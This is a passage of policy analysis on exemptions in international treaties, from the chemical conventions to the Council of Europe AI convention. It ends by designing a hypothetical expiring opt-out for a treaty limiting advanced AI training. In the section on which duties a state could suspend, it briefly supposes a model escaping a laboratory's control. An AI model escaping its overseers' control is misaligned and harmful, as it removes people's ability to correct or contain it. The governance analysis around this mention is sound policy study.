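### Which rules made exemptions end

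| Agreement | Who decides on more time | Who has to justify it | If nobody acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Convention | The parties together | The exempt state, a year ahead | The exemption ends | One state has received an extension |
| Minamata Convention | The parties together, once only | The exempt state | The exemption ends | Ten states' product exemptions lapsed; three received extensions |
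| Services agreement | No one; each member sets its own end date | No one has to win approval to continue | An exemption without an end date continues | Members were still reviewing exemptions in 2022 |
| Montreal Protocol | The parties, by changing the timetable for the group | A country that says it lacks funds or technology | The duty begins | China and India stopped making CFCs early, with later illegal production in China |

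The most important difference is what happens if nobody acts. Under the Stockholm and Minamata conventions, an exemption ends unless the parties agree to extend it, so disagreement is enough to end it. In the services agreement, an exemption without an end date continues until the member that holds it gives it up, even if other members disagree.

One duty in the Minamata Convention works the other way round. Parties must stop using mercury to make vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, but only five years after the conference has established that mercury-free methods are technically and economically feasible. In November 2025 the European Union, Norway and the United States proposed that the conference make that finding. One party refused to accept the evidence, and Zero Mercury Working Group's *ZMWG summary and considerations on the outcome of COP 6* (2025) identifies it as China.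 The conference postponed the decision until its next meeting, in June 2027.

At the same meeting, Thailand could keep its exemption only if every party agreed, while China could postpone a deadline on its own. The cases also differ because PVC matters far more to China's economy than mercury lamps do to Thailand's. But a large economy has the most to gain from a rule that a duty begins only when all parties agree that it should.

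The duty to justify an extension had a smaller effect than the automatic end date. All four governments that formally asked for more time under the two conventions received at least some, including Bangladesh, which had admitted large gaps in its evidence. But the review made Bangladesh and India ask for less. It may also have discouraged other governments from applying, although some had probably found substitutes and no longer needed an exemption.

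A final deadline for exemptions matters most once the parties have shown that they are reluctant to refuse requests for more time. The Stockholm Convention has no such deadline, so South Korea could apply again before its foam exemption ends in June 2030. Thailand's and India's extensions for mercury products also run out in 2030, but after that only an amendment to the Minamata Convention could give them more time.

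## Exceptions in the AI treaty texts written so far

The first binding treaty on artificial intelligence bans all reservations but one. Unlike the chemical and mercury conventions, it sets no end date for any of its exceptions. Researchers have drafted much stricter treaties on advanced AI, which mostly exempt kinds of activity rather than particular states.

### The Council of Europe's convention

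The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, people must be able to find out about an AI system that seriously affects their rights and to challenge its decisions. The convention doesn't limit how powerful a system may be, so it requires far less of AI developers than the researchers' drafts do.

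Article 34 permits only one reservation. It lets a federal state limit its duties under the convention to what its constitutional division of powers allows, but the central government must still apply the convention. If the United States ratified with this reservation, the federal government would have to inform California of the provisions that fall under state powers and encourage it to apply them, but would not have to make it do so. The United States, Canada and Switzerland all signed without making the reservation, but each can still make it when ratifying.

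The larger exceptions are in Article 3, which defines the convention's scope.

| Exception | How a state uses it | What the state still owes | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of states or provinces | Reservation on signing or joining | Application by the central government | No end date |
| Private companies | Declaration that it will take "other appropriate measures" | Action on the risks, in line with the convention's purpose, and regular reports | No end date |
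| National security | No formal step | Respect for international law and its own democratic institutions | No end date |
| Research on systems not yet available for use | No formal step | Exchange of information on serious risks, where appropriate | For each system, when it becomes available or when testing could interfere with human rights |
| National defence | No formal step | Nothing under the convention | No end date |

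The exception for companies is the closest to an opt-out declaration. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other private activity, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Either way, it must address the risks, so a state can choose how to meet the duty but can't suspend it. But "appropriate" is vague enough to let a government do very little.

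Three parties or signatories have so far declared how they will deal with private companies, and their texts appear in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway declared on signing that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies. The EU made the same commitment on ratifying, to be carried out through its AI Act. Ukraine said it would take other appropriate measures but did not name any.

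Ukraine also declared that the convention would not apply in territory under Russian occupation until Russia's aggression ends and Ukraine regains control of its borders. This is the only exception claimed by any of the three that includes a condition for ending it. Ukraine added that condition itself, as Article 32, which lets a state specify the territories where the convention applies, does not require one.

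A party can amend its declaration on companies at any time, and Article 3 does not require the new choice to be stricter, so Norway could later switch to other appropriate measures. The convention requires each party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it deals with public and private uses of AI. Other governments can use these reports to ask why a party has done little about companies, but Article 3 does not let them overturn its choice.

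The exceptions for security, defence and research are harder to monitor, because a state does not have to announce that it is relying on them. A state that makes an Article 124 declaration at least tells other members what it has excluded. If an intelligence agency uses AI to sort intercepted messages, its government can treat this as a national security activity without telling anyone, and the reporting duty does not cover it.

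The research exception would be the most damaging one in a treaty on advanced AI. When a company trains a new model, nobody can use the system yet, so most of that work falls outside the convention. A treaty meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous system would have to cover this stage of development.

Removing an exception later would also be very difficult. Under Article 28 of the AI convention, an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single government could keep an exception in place for all the others. This is stricter than the seven-eighths rule that has kept Article 124 in the Rome Statute. Leaving the AI convention is easier, since a party can withdraw on little more than three months' notice, compared with a year for the Rome Statute.

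### Which governments wanted the exceptions

In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report for the Global Public Policy Institute, Hoxtell (2025) writes that the exemptions for companies and national security will probably make the convention less effective, but also made it attractive to more states. His account of the negotiations, based partly on interviews, shows that the two exemptions had different sponsors.

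The EU wanted the convention to cover companies unless a government opted out. The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, wanted it to cover them only if a government opted in. As Hoxtell describes them, neither proposal had a time limit. He treats the final text as a victory for the American proposal, though it lies somewhere between the two, because every party has to do something about companies and, as the European Commission had insisted, state which approach it has chosen.

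The American position reflected the government's limited legal powers. Congress had passed no general law on private AI, and the Biden administration could regulate little beyond the government's own use of AI and the work of its contractors. American negotiators said the United States could sign only with an opt-in.

A temporary exception might have suited this problem better than a permanent choice, because time could have removed the obstacle. The United States could have agreed that duties for companies would begin after, say, seven years, which would have given Congress time to legislate. It might still have refused, because the administration could not promise that Congress would act.

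The two sides swapped positions on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, partly because governments that abuse human rights, such as China's, would then have to accept limits on their security services or stay out. EU governments had just insisted on excluding security and defence from the AI Act, citing the EU treaty's rule that national security is a matter for each member state. They gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it, and the United States eventually gave way. A seven-year delay would not have resolved the European objection, which concerned who has authority over national security.

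The EU gave up little by conceding on companies, since the AI Act would regulate companies in the EU anyway. Companies seem to have found the treaty harmless. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the participants, but business attendance at the plenary meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft, when it was clear that the treaty would create no new direct duties for companies. Human rights organisations objected that most of the risks come from the private sector.

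### Who has joined

The convention has 21 signatories. Albania signed most recently, in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories are 15 of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, five other countries (the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay), and the EU, which signed on behalf of its 27 member states.

As of early December 2026, only the EU was known to have ratified the convention. According to the Council of Europe, it did so on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members. Even if all four came in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before April 2027.

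Hoxtell's view that the exemptions widened the convention's appeal is right about signatures, since all four governments that pressed for the opt-in signed, Britain and the United States on the first day and Canada and Japan five months later. But a signature does not oblige a state to carry out the convention, and none of the four has ratified it so far. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The EU, the only party that has ratified, had argued against the opt-in and chose to apply the principles to companies in full.

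China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed. Its absence is weak evidence about whether the exceptions were generous enough, because China cannot join without an invitation. Under Article 31, a state that did not help draft the convention can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party agrees to invite it. Any party can therefore block such a state, although Hoxtell describes the convention as open to any state. A treaty that depended on both the United States and China would need a different rule for joining.

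### The superintelligence agreement

In their drafts, the researchers instead assume that the treaty has to include the United States and China and govern how developers train AI. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that wants to halt the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

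*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs are not controlled. The ban is strict even by the standards of 2025, when training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times the permitted number of operations.

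Most of the draft's exceptions apply to activities, regardless of who carries them out. Companies may keep running existing AI services. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate models remains lawful as long as it does not advance general capabilities. A government does not have to claim these exceptions in a declaration, and it cannot negotiate wider ones for itself.

Article VII requires inspectors to verify that AI chips are doing only permitted work, but its fifth paragraph allows different methods at different sites. Sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues propose this to make the agreement more acceptable, but admit that it could backfire if other states thought it unfair.

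This is a much narrower concession than the Council of Europe's exception for national security. Under the draft, an army could protect its secrets but could not train a prohibited model, and inspectors would still have to satisfy themselves that it had not. Like that exception, the lighter inspection has no end date. An end date would make little sense, since a military data centre will be just as sensitive in ten years. The danger is that a government might label more and more sites as sensitive, which a time limit would not prevent.

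The halt would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Someone would have to decide when that point had come. The draft puts the agreement under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. It keeps the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, which avoids the deadlock of a unanimity rule. But if either country had a temporary exception, the council would be the body best placed to extend it, and that country would hold a leading seat there.

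Scher and colleagues also set out stages that build up to the full agreement, and their draft includes a schedule for registering chips. Such stages make the start of a treaty easier for all its members, not just a reluctant one.

The draft relies more on pressure than on exceptions to bring in reluctant states. Members would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, could impose sanctions on states that stayed out, and would disrupt attempts to build superintelligence if necessary. They would also let states that joined keep using their chips under supervision. This might well work on smaller countries once the United States and China had joined. But a temporary opt-out would most need to attract those two, and no other group of countries could put comparable pressure on them.

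### Thresholds that move and pauses that depend on audits

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the other proposals before offering its own. It compares risk thresholds, regulations, types of agreement, and supporting work such as audits, verification and incentives. The review has no headings for reservations, withdrawal or temporary exceptions.

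The proposals differ on how much computing power should trigger regulation. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who in 2023 drafted a treaty for a global cap on computing power, set the threshold at 10^21 operations. The campaign group PauseAI sets it at 10^25, ten thousand times higher. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, because better algorithms let developers build the same model with less computing power. Other researchers suggest a review every couple of months.

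A regular review keeps the treaty from going out of date, but it makes the burden of joining harder to predict. If the threshold falls as algorithms improve, the rules will reach more companies each year. That weakens the attraction of a delay. In the earlier model of a state's decision to join, suppose that the burden grows by a yearly rate g, smaller than the discount rate r. With a yearly benefit of b and a window of T years, the largest initial burden the state will accept is then

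b × ((r − g)/r) × e^((r − g)T).

With r at 5 per cent and g at 2 per cent, a seven-year window raises the acceptable burden by only 23 per cent, instead of 42, and from a lower starting point of 0.6b. The gain is smaller because the opt-out covers the early years, when the duty is lightest. A government with these worries might care more about a vote on the threshold than about a few years' delay.

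Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers above a computing threshold would have to pass audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The heaviest duty, the pause, would therefore begin with an audit finding and not on a set date. A government that doubts the danger might accept this more easily than an immediate halt, because it would expect the pause never to come.

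The drawback is that a government may be able to influence the finding. Audits that require deep access to a model also require security clearances, so an institute may be able to carry them out only on models developed in its own country. Scholefield and colleagues say the institutes would probably have to recognise each other's results. The American institute would then judge American models and a Chinese body Chinese ones. Either government could hold off a pause at home, much as China reportedly held off the mercury convention's rule on PVC.

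A reluctant government could find plenty to dispute in the science. Scholefield and colleagues note that tests of AI models cannot yet certify that a system is safe, and that small changes to a test's wording can alter the result. A fixed starting date is cruder than a condition based on such tests, but nobody can dispute whether it has arrived.

Some researchers would rather begin with a framework convention, a broad treaty whose detailed duties come later in separate protocols. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend listing the likely protocols at the outset, with timetables for negotiating them. A hesitant state could join the framework and wait before accepting a protocol. This would give it much the same relief as an opt-out, but the relief would not end automatically, because a timetable for negotiations does not oblige any state to ratify the result.

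### What governments accepted in 2026

Governments have shown more interest in voluntary commitments than in any of these drafts. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

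The accord covers the private developers that the United States had kept out of the Council of Europe's binding rules, and it gives them deadlines of weeks where a treaty might allow years. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that wants an exception can stop complying. Because the accord is between one government and companies, it places no duty on China or any other state.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal, and exceptions would matter only if it were binding, because governments can sign a statement of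 principles without needing a way out of it.

No government is known to have proposed a temporary exception to a binding duty on AI. In the only negotiations that have produced a binding text, the United States and the EU each obtained a permanent exception, so neither had reason to ask for a temporary one.

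## Designing an expiring opt-out for an AI treaty

The clause below is hypothetical and is meant to test the idea of a temporary opt-out from a strict treaty on advanced AI. It belongs to an imagined treaty much like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, with a limit on training runs, a register of AI chips, and inspections. The imagined treaty also forbids reservations, so a state can claim no exception beyond the one in the clause.

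### Which duties a state could suspend

A duty is a candidate for the opt-out only if the other parties could still check the core obligations while one state had suspended that duty. The limit on training runs fails this test because it is the obligation the other parties want to check. Registration of large chip clusters fails too, since inspectors cannot monitor chips they can't locate.

A duty to report incidents also belongs in the core. If a model escaped from a laboratory's control, other governments might not find out until the damage reached them, and reporting the escape takes little effort. The United States and China accepted the principle in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to hold regular talks on AI, with the next round due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*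 (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), do not specify which incidents a government must report or how soon, so a treaty would have to specify both.

The two remaining duties a state might suspend are admitting foreign inspectors to classified sites and disclosing military models that already exist when the treaty begins.

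| Duty | Could a state suspend it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training runs | No | It is the purpose of the treaty |
| Registration of large chip clusters | No | Nobody can check chips in unknown places |
| Notice of incidents | No | Other states may have no other warning |
| Entry of foreign inspectors to classified sites | Perhaps | Monitoring from outside might replace it for a time |
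| Disclosure of existing military models | Perhaps | The limit on new training still applies, and inspectors check it through the chips |

Each "perhaps" raises difficulties. Scholefield and colleagues want their treaty to cover both military and civilian models, with no exemption even for an international research laboratory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military AI needs rigorous checks by several parties, whereas current AI commitments rely on states and companies to check themselves.

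Verification at classified sites depends on how much outsiders can learn without going in. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving former missile plants, but not enter the plants. Scher and colleagues think similar monitoring of a data centre's power, heat and network traffic would give some clues, but they doubt it would be enough without cameras, devices on the chips or people inside. Slow network cables would help, because training needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does, but someone has to confirm that the cables are in place.

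The best reason for making the opt-out temporary is that monitoring tools may improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that many mechanisms for monitoring chips are at the design stage and far fewer could be deployed now. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret. In three years, a government might accept monitoring devices that would spare it visits from foreign inspectors altogether.

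Until then, the clause needs a fallback such as Article VII of the institute's draft, under which a state must switch off a site's chips if the monitoring agency cannot tell what they are doing. Under that rule, a declaring state could keep foreigners out of a military data centre but could not run chips there that the agency cannot check.

If inspectors find a powerful undisclosed military model in the treaty's third year, they need to know whether the state trained it before the treaty or in breach of it. A declaring state could therefore deposit a digital fingerprint of each undisclosed model on the first day. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's files, which reveals nothing useful about the model but changes if anyone alters it. Nobody can deposit the fingerprint of a model that does not exist yet, so the agency could treat any model found later without a matching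 fingerprint as a breach unless the state proved otherwise.

But a fingerprint does not show what a model can do. Scher and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. That assumption is now hard to defend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported in its *Data Insights* in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. A secret military model that can do AI research could help a state evade the treaty without any new training run.

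The state should therefore still describe each model's purpose and capabilities to the agency in confidence. Scher and colleagues suggest, as an early step towards their proposed agreement, that the United States and China make such disclosures to each other every year, leaving out the models' inner workings. The opt-out would then suspend only outside examination of the model itself.

### The largest clusters go first

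The delay in Article 124 was meant mainly to satisfy powerful states, above all France. Scher and colleagues do the opposite in their timetable for registering chips, which gives larger clusters less time. The table measures clusters in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The last column shows how long the smallest cluster in each range would need to reach 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for a training run.

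| Size of cluster | Registration deadline | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| More than 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| More than 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

A company with 20,000 chips gets a day, while a university with 20 gets two years. Scher and colleagues explain that the largest clusters can reach the limit soonest and are the easiest to find, and that relatively few sites hold most of the world's chips. (Article V of the same draft is stricter about small clusters and requires a complete register within 120 days.)

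The two right-hand columns nearly match. Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster just over the size threshold could finish a prohibited run if it started on the first day. The exception is at the very top, where 100,000 chips could finish one in under three hours.

This suggests that an exemption for an unchecked site should end before the site could finish a prohibited run. On the draft's figures, a site left unchecked for two years could safely hold no more than 16 H100-equivalents, and one left for six months no more than about 64. A military data centre may hold thousands. Even these limits are generous, because the draft sets a limit ten times lower for further training of models that predate the agreement.

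A useful opt-out therefore cannot exempt a site from all checking. It can only replace one method of checking with another, which is why the fallback of switching chips off matters so much. For the same reason, the opt-out cannot change the registration timetable, even if the United States or China might want a delay.

### How long the opt-out could last

A seven-year opt-out was long for the International Criminal Court and would be extremely long for AI. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held, the computing power sold each quarter would be 2.5^T times its starting level after T years.

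| Length of opt-out | Growth in quarterly sales | Share of all computing power sold since the opt-out began |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.6-fold | 37 per cent |
| Two years | 6-fold | 84 per cent |
| Seven years | About 600-fold | 99.8 per cent |

The last column is only a rough guide, because it assumes that sales had always grown at this rate and that no chips wear out. The 600-fold rise in the seven-year row would need an enormous expansion of factories and power supplies, so it is not a forecast either. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed since 2024, though they are not statistically significant, and a strict treaty might also limit chip production. But growth would have to be far slower before a seven-year opt-out looked reasonable.

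Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms have also cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. Multiplying this rate by the one for chips gives 7.5-fold growth a year, or about 56-fold over two years. The draft bans much of the research behind those improvements in algorithms, so a treaty that worked would slow them, but a government with a secret project would try to speed them up.

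An AI treaty could contain the growth by limiting the opt-out to chips already installed at named sites, much as the landmine deferral covered only older mines. Under the table's assumptions, even if every chip in the world were at an exempt site at the start, those chips would make up only 16 per cent of computing power two years later.

However, Scher and colleagues point out that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share, and 10,000 old chips can still train a prohibited model. The freeze mainly stops a government from moving its newest chips into exempt buildings. Without it, exempt sites could grow very quickly, because the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

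Two years looks like a sensible maximum for the opt-out. It reaches the optimistic end of the estimate for tamper-resistant chip monitoring and gives governments time to prepare their sites for visitors. But a two-year opt-out offers little to a reluctant state and may be too short to change its decision. In the earlier model of a state's decision to join, with a discount rate of 5 per cent, a two-year delay raises the largest acceptable burden by about 11 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for seven years.

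### A date, a quantity of chips or a level of ability

A fixed expiry date is hard to dispute, but it does not adjust for how fast AI is improving. In 2023, quarterly sales of computing power were growing about sixfold a year. At that pace, they would rise 36-fold during a two-year opt-out, compared with sixfold during a one-year opt-out.

The treaty could instead end the opt-out when the declaring state's total computing power reached four times its level on the first day. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, this would take about 18 months. The treaty's technical agency could measure the total from the chip register and from manufacturers' sales records.

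The declaring state would then have a reason to hide chips, and trade records suggest that this might be hard to detect. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Independent researchers could help with the count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a dataset of more than 500 systems from public information, but a government hiding a new system would not publish information about it.

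A count of chips can also miss changes in what the chips can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

A trigger based on models' abilities would track the danger more closely. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical agency tests models that developers train under the treaty. It could not test military models that a declaring state withheld, so it would have to judge from the models it could see. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a scientific commission assess the risk and a political council set the thresholds. Where scientists disagree, the most cautious estimates would apply.

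Such tests can raise false alarms. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, it may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. This would be a serious objection to halting an industry because of one test, but it matters less here because the declaring state would lose only some months of secrecy from a false alarm.

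The clause can combine a two-year limit with a chip count and ability tests, provided that the count and the tests can only shorten the window. If the count is disputed or the scientists cannot agree, the opt-out still ends after two years. Under the mercury convention's rule on PVC, by contrast, disagreement postpones the deadline.

### When two states matter most

France's declaration left the Court free to try other members' soldiers for war crimes elsewhere. It did not make a massacre in another country more likely, and no other founding member copied it. But an opt-out by the United States or China would weaken the whole AI treaty, because much of what the other parties wanted to check would be in those two countries. Every site that Epoch AI names as the largest AI data centre at some point since August 2024 is in the United States.

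Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 60 per cent of the computing power a treaty covers, China has 20 per cent and the other parties share the rest. If the United States closed all its sites to foreign inspectors, they could enter sites with only 40 per cent of the total. If China did the same, that share would fall to 20 per cent, even if every other party complied fully. A real opt-out for classified sites would be narrower, but each government decides what to classify, so it could widen the opt-out by classifying more sites.

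The race between the United States and China makes even a short exemption risky. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. In October 2026, Epoch AI similarly found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber abilities. A two-year exemption from the training limit would give the follower time to overtake the leader, which is another reason to keep that limit in the core.

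Even an opt-out from inspections gives other governments a reason to copy it. Each of two governments would most like to inspect the other's classified sites while keeping its own closed. Its second choice might be for both to open their sites, and its third for both to keep them closed. The worst result would be to open its own sites while the other's stayed closed. These preferences create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government does better by closing its sites whatever the other does. Both therefore close them, although both would have preferred mutual inspection.

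Reciprocity can change the result. Suppose that when the United States makes a declaration, China no longer has to admit American inspectors to its classified sites or let the United States see what other inspectors find there. Either government would then lose access to inspections of the other's classified sites by closing its own, so it would opt out only if it preferred secrecy on both sides to inspection on both sides. The Rome Statute could not use this remedy, because accepting the Court's jurisdiction is not a reciprocal duty.

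Scher and colleagues' draft requires the technical agency to give the United States and China everything it learns. A state that declared an opt-out would therefore keep receiving reports on its rival's sites, so the opt-out clause would have to restrict those reports. Reciprocity should not extend to the agency's own inspectors. If they lost access to Chinese sites every time the United States declared an opt-out, the treaty would have a gap in China as well as in the United States.

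None of this helps if both governments prefer mutual secrecy, which is quite possible for military sites. Both would then opt out on the first day, and the treaty would depend entirely on monitoring from outside.

### The case against any exception

The simplest argument is that a single evasion may be enough to make the treaty fail. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, was published alongside a 2025 book on superintelligence. It compares the creation of "even a single ASI" (artificial superintelligence) outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Most treaties can survive some cheating. If a country conceals a few thousand landmines, the millions that others destroyed are still gone. But a treaty against superintelligence might fail completely because of one dangerous project, even if it prevented a thousand others.

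Small risks also add up. If 50 exempt sites each have a 1 per cent chance a year of hiding a successful prohibited project, the chance that at least one succeeds over two years is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The figures are invented, and real risks would not be independent, but the example shows why a drafter should worry about the number of exempt sites as well as the length of the exemption.

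The other side can answer that the same arithmetic applies to a treaty the main powers refuse to join, except that nobody then inspects any of their sites. Scher and colleagues themselves insist that a halt must extend to all countries, and regard the United States and China as essential. Scholefield and colleagues also say that an effective treaty would need both. If a limited concession on inspections would bring them in, making it would be better than having a perfect treaty without them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group begin, provided the rules eventually apply to everyone, but they leave open how to persuade states to accept limits on their own technology.

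A simple comparison helps to locate the disagreement. Let p be the chance that the major AI powers join a treaty without exceptions, and r the amount by which that treaty would then reduce the risk of disaster. Let p′ and r′ be the same quantities for a treaty with the opt-out, and assume that either treaty achieves nothing if they stay out. The opt-out is worthwhile if

p′ × r′ > p × r.

If a treaty with an opt-out would reduce risk by three-quarters as much as one without, the opt-out has to raise the chance of joining by more than a third, for instance from 30 per cent to over 40. Opponents of exceptions think any gap is likely to be fatal, so the treaty with an opt-out would reduce risk by close to zero and no increase in participation could justify it. Supporters think the chance of joining without an opt-out is close to zero, so almost any reduction is better than none.

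The opponents are right about the core obligations. Letting a state train prohibited models for even a few months could reduce r′ to zero, and it is hard to see what the other parties would gain from its membership in the meantime. The effect of an opt-out from inspections of classified sites depends on detection technology. If outsiders can detect a large training run without entering the building, r′ may be nearly as high as r.

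The supporters' argument also has a weakness, because a delay may not raise p′ very much. A government that fears exposing military secrets to foreign inspectors will fear it just as much in two years. In the Council of Europe's negotiations, governments insisted on permanent exceptions for security. An expiring opt-out addresses the fear of inspection only if, by the time it ends, remote monitoring has improved or governments have come to trust the inspectors.

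### Duties during the opt-out, and leaving afterwards

An AI treaty could set the rules that Article 124 lacks on a state's duties during the opt-out and on acts committed in that period. A state that opted out would keep tamper-proof records of what the chips at its exempt sites did, sealed inside its own territory. Inspectors would open the records when the opt-out ended. A government planning to cheat would know that its records would eventually be inspected, but it could decide that the inspections would not matter once it had built a superintelligence.

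The harder problem is a state that joins, keeps its most sensitive sites closed for two years, and then leaves. Scher and colleagues' draft already makes leaving far more burdensome than the Rome Statute does. A state must give 12 months' notice, and during that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under supervision. It may withdraw only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but the state itself decides whether they have.

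The opt-out clause could also bar a declaring state from giving notice of withdrawal until a year after its opt-out ends. With the 12 months' notice, the state would undergo at least two years of full inspection before it could leave. Without this bar, a state could give notice on its first day and leave halfway through its opt-out.

A treaty's wording cannot physically stop a nuclear power from leaving. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed. They mention stronger methods that their draft does not adopt. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters, or manufacturers could build chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working.

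Those methods would make a promise to stay much more credible, but they would also deter the governments the opt-out is meant to attract. The Pentagon is very unlikely to accept an off switch controlled by China in return for two years without visits from Chinese inspectors. A waiting period before withdrawal would make the promise less credible than those methods would, but governments are more likely to agree to it.

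### The hypothetical clause

In plain words, the clause might read:

1. When it joins, a state may declare that foreign inspectors will not enter certain classified sites, that it will not let others examine certain military models, or both. It must list the sites and models for the agency in confidence. It may make no other exception.
2. The limits on training, the registration of chips and the duty to report incidents apply in full from the first day.
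3. Each listed site must have been operating before the treaty opened for signature, and the state may not add chips to it. The agency will monitor the site from outside. If it cannot tell what the chips are doing, the state must switch them off.
4. The state will give the agency a fingerprint of each listed model and a confidential description of its abilities. It may not train the model further.
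5. While the declaration lasts, the state may not send its own inspectors to other parties' classified sites or examine their military models, and the agency will not share its findings about them with that state.
6. The declaration ends two years after the treaty enters into force. It ends sooner if the state's computing power reaches four times its starting level, or if the agency's scientists find that models have reached an agreed level of danger. Nobody can renew or extend it.
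7. The state will keep sealed records of activity at each listed site and open them to inspectors when the declaration ends.
8. The state may not give notice of withdrawal until one year after that.

The two years would start on the same day for every state, as the opt-out period for older landmines did, so a state that joined late would get less time. The treaty should enter into force only when both the United States and China have ratified it, so that both get the full two years.

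The clause fails if monitoring from outside cannot distinguish a prohibited training run from ordinary use. The agency would then have to order the state to turn off its military chips, and the state would probably refuse. Surprise inspections might not solve this problem, because in Scher and colleagues' draft they need the approval of a council on which the United States and China each have a veto, so either could block an inspection of its own site. The clause would need a rule barring a state from voting on inspections of itself.

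A firm end date also fails if the two powers can change it, as they could under the same draft while they were the council's only members. The version in *If Anyone Builds It* gives the council 15 members and requires a two-thirds majority for special exemptions, so the two powers would need at least eight other votes. The end date would need at least that much protection, and preferably a rule that any change requires the consent of all parties.

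A third failure could come from models that already exist when the treaty begins. If a military has a model that can do AI research with little help, the danger comes from running it, so a limit on new training would be too late to prevent it. The treaty would then have to make disclosing that model a core obligation, and a state could suspend only its duty to admit inspectors to classified sites.
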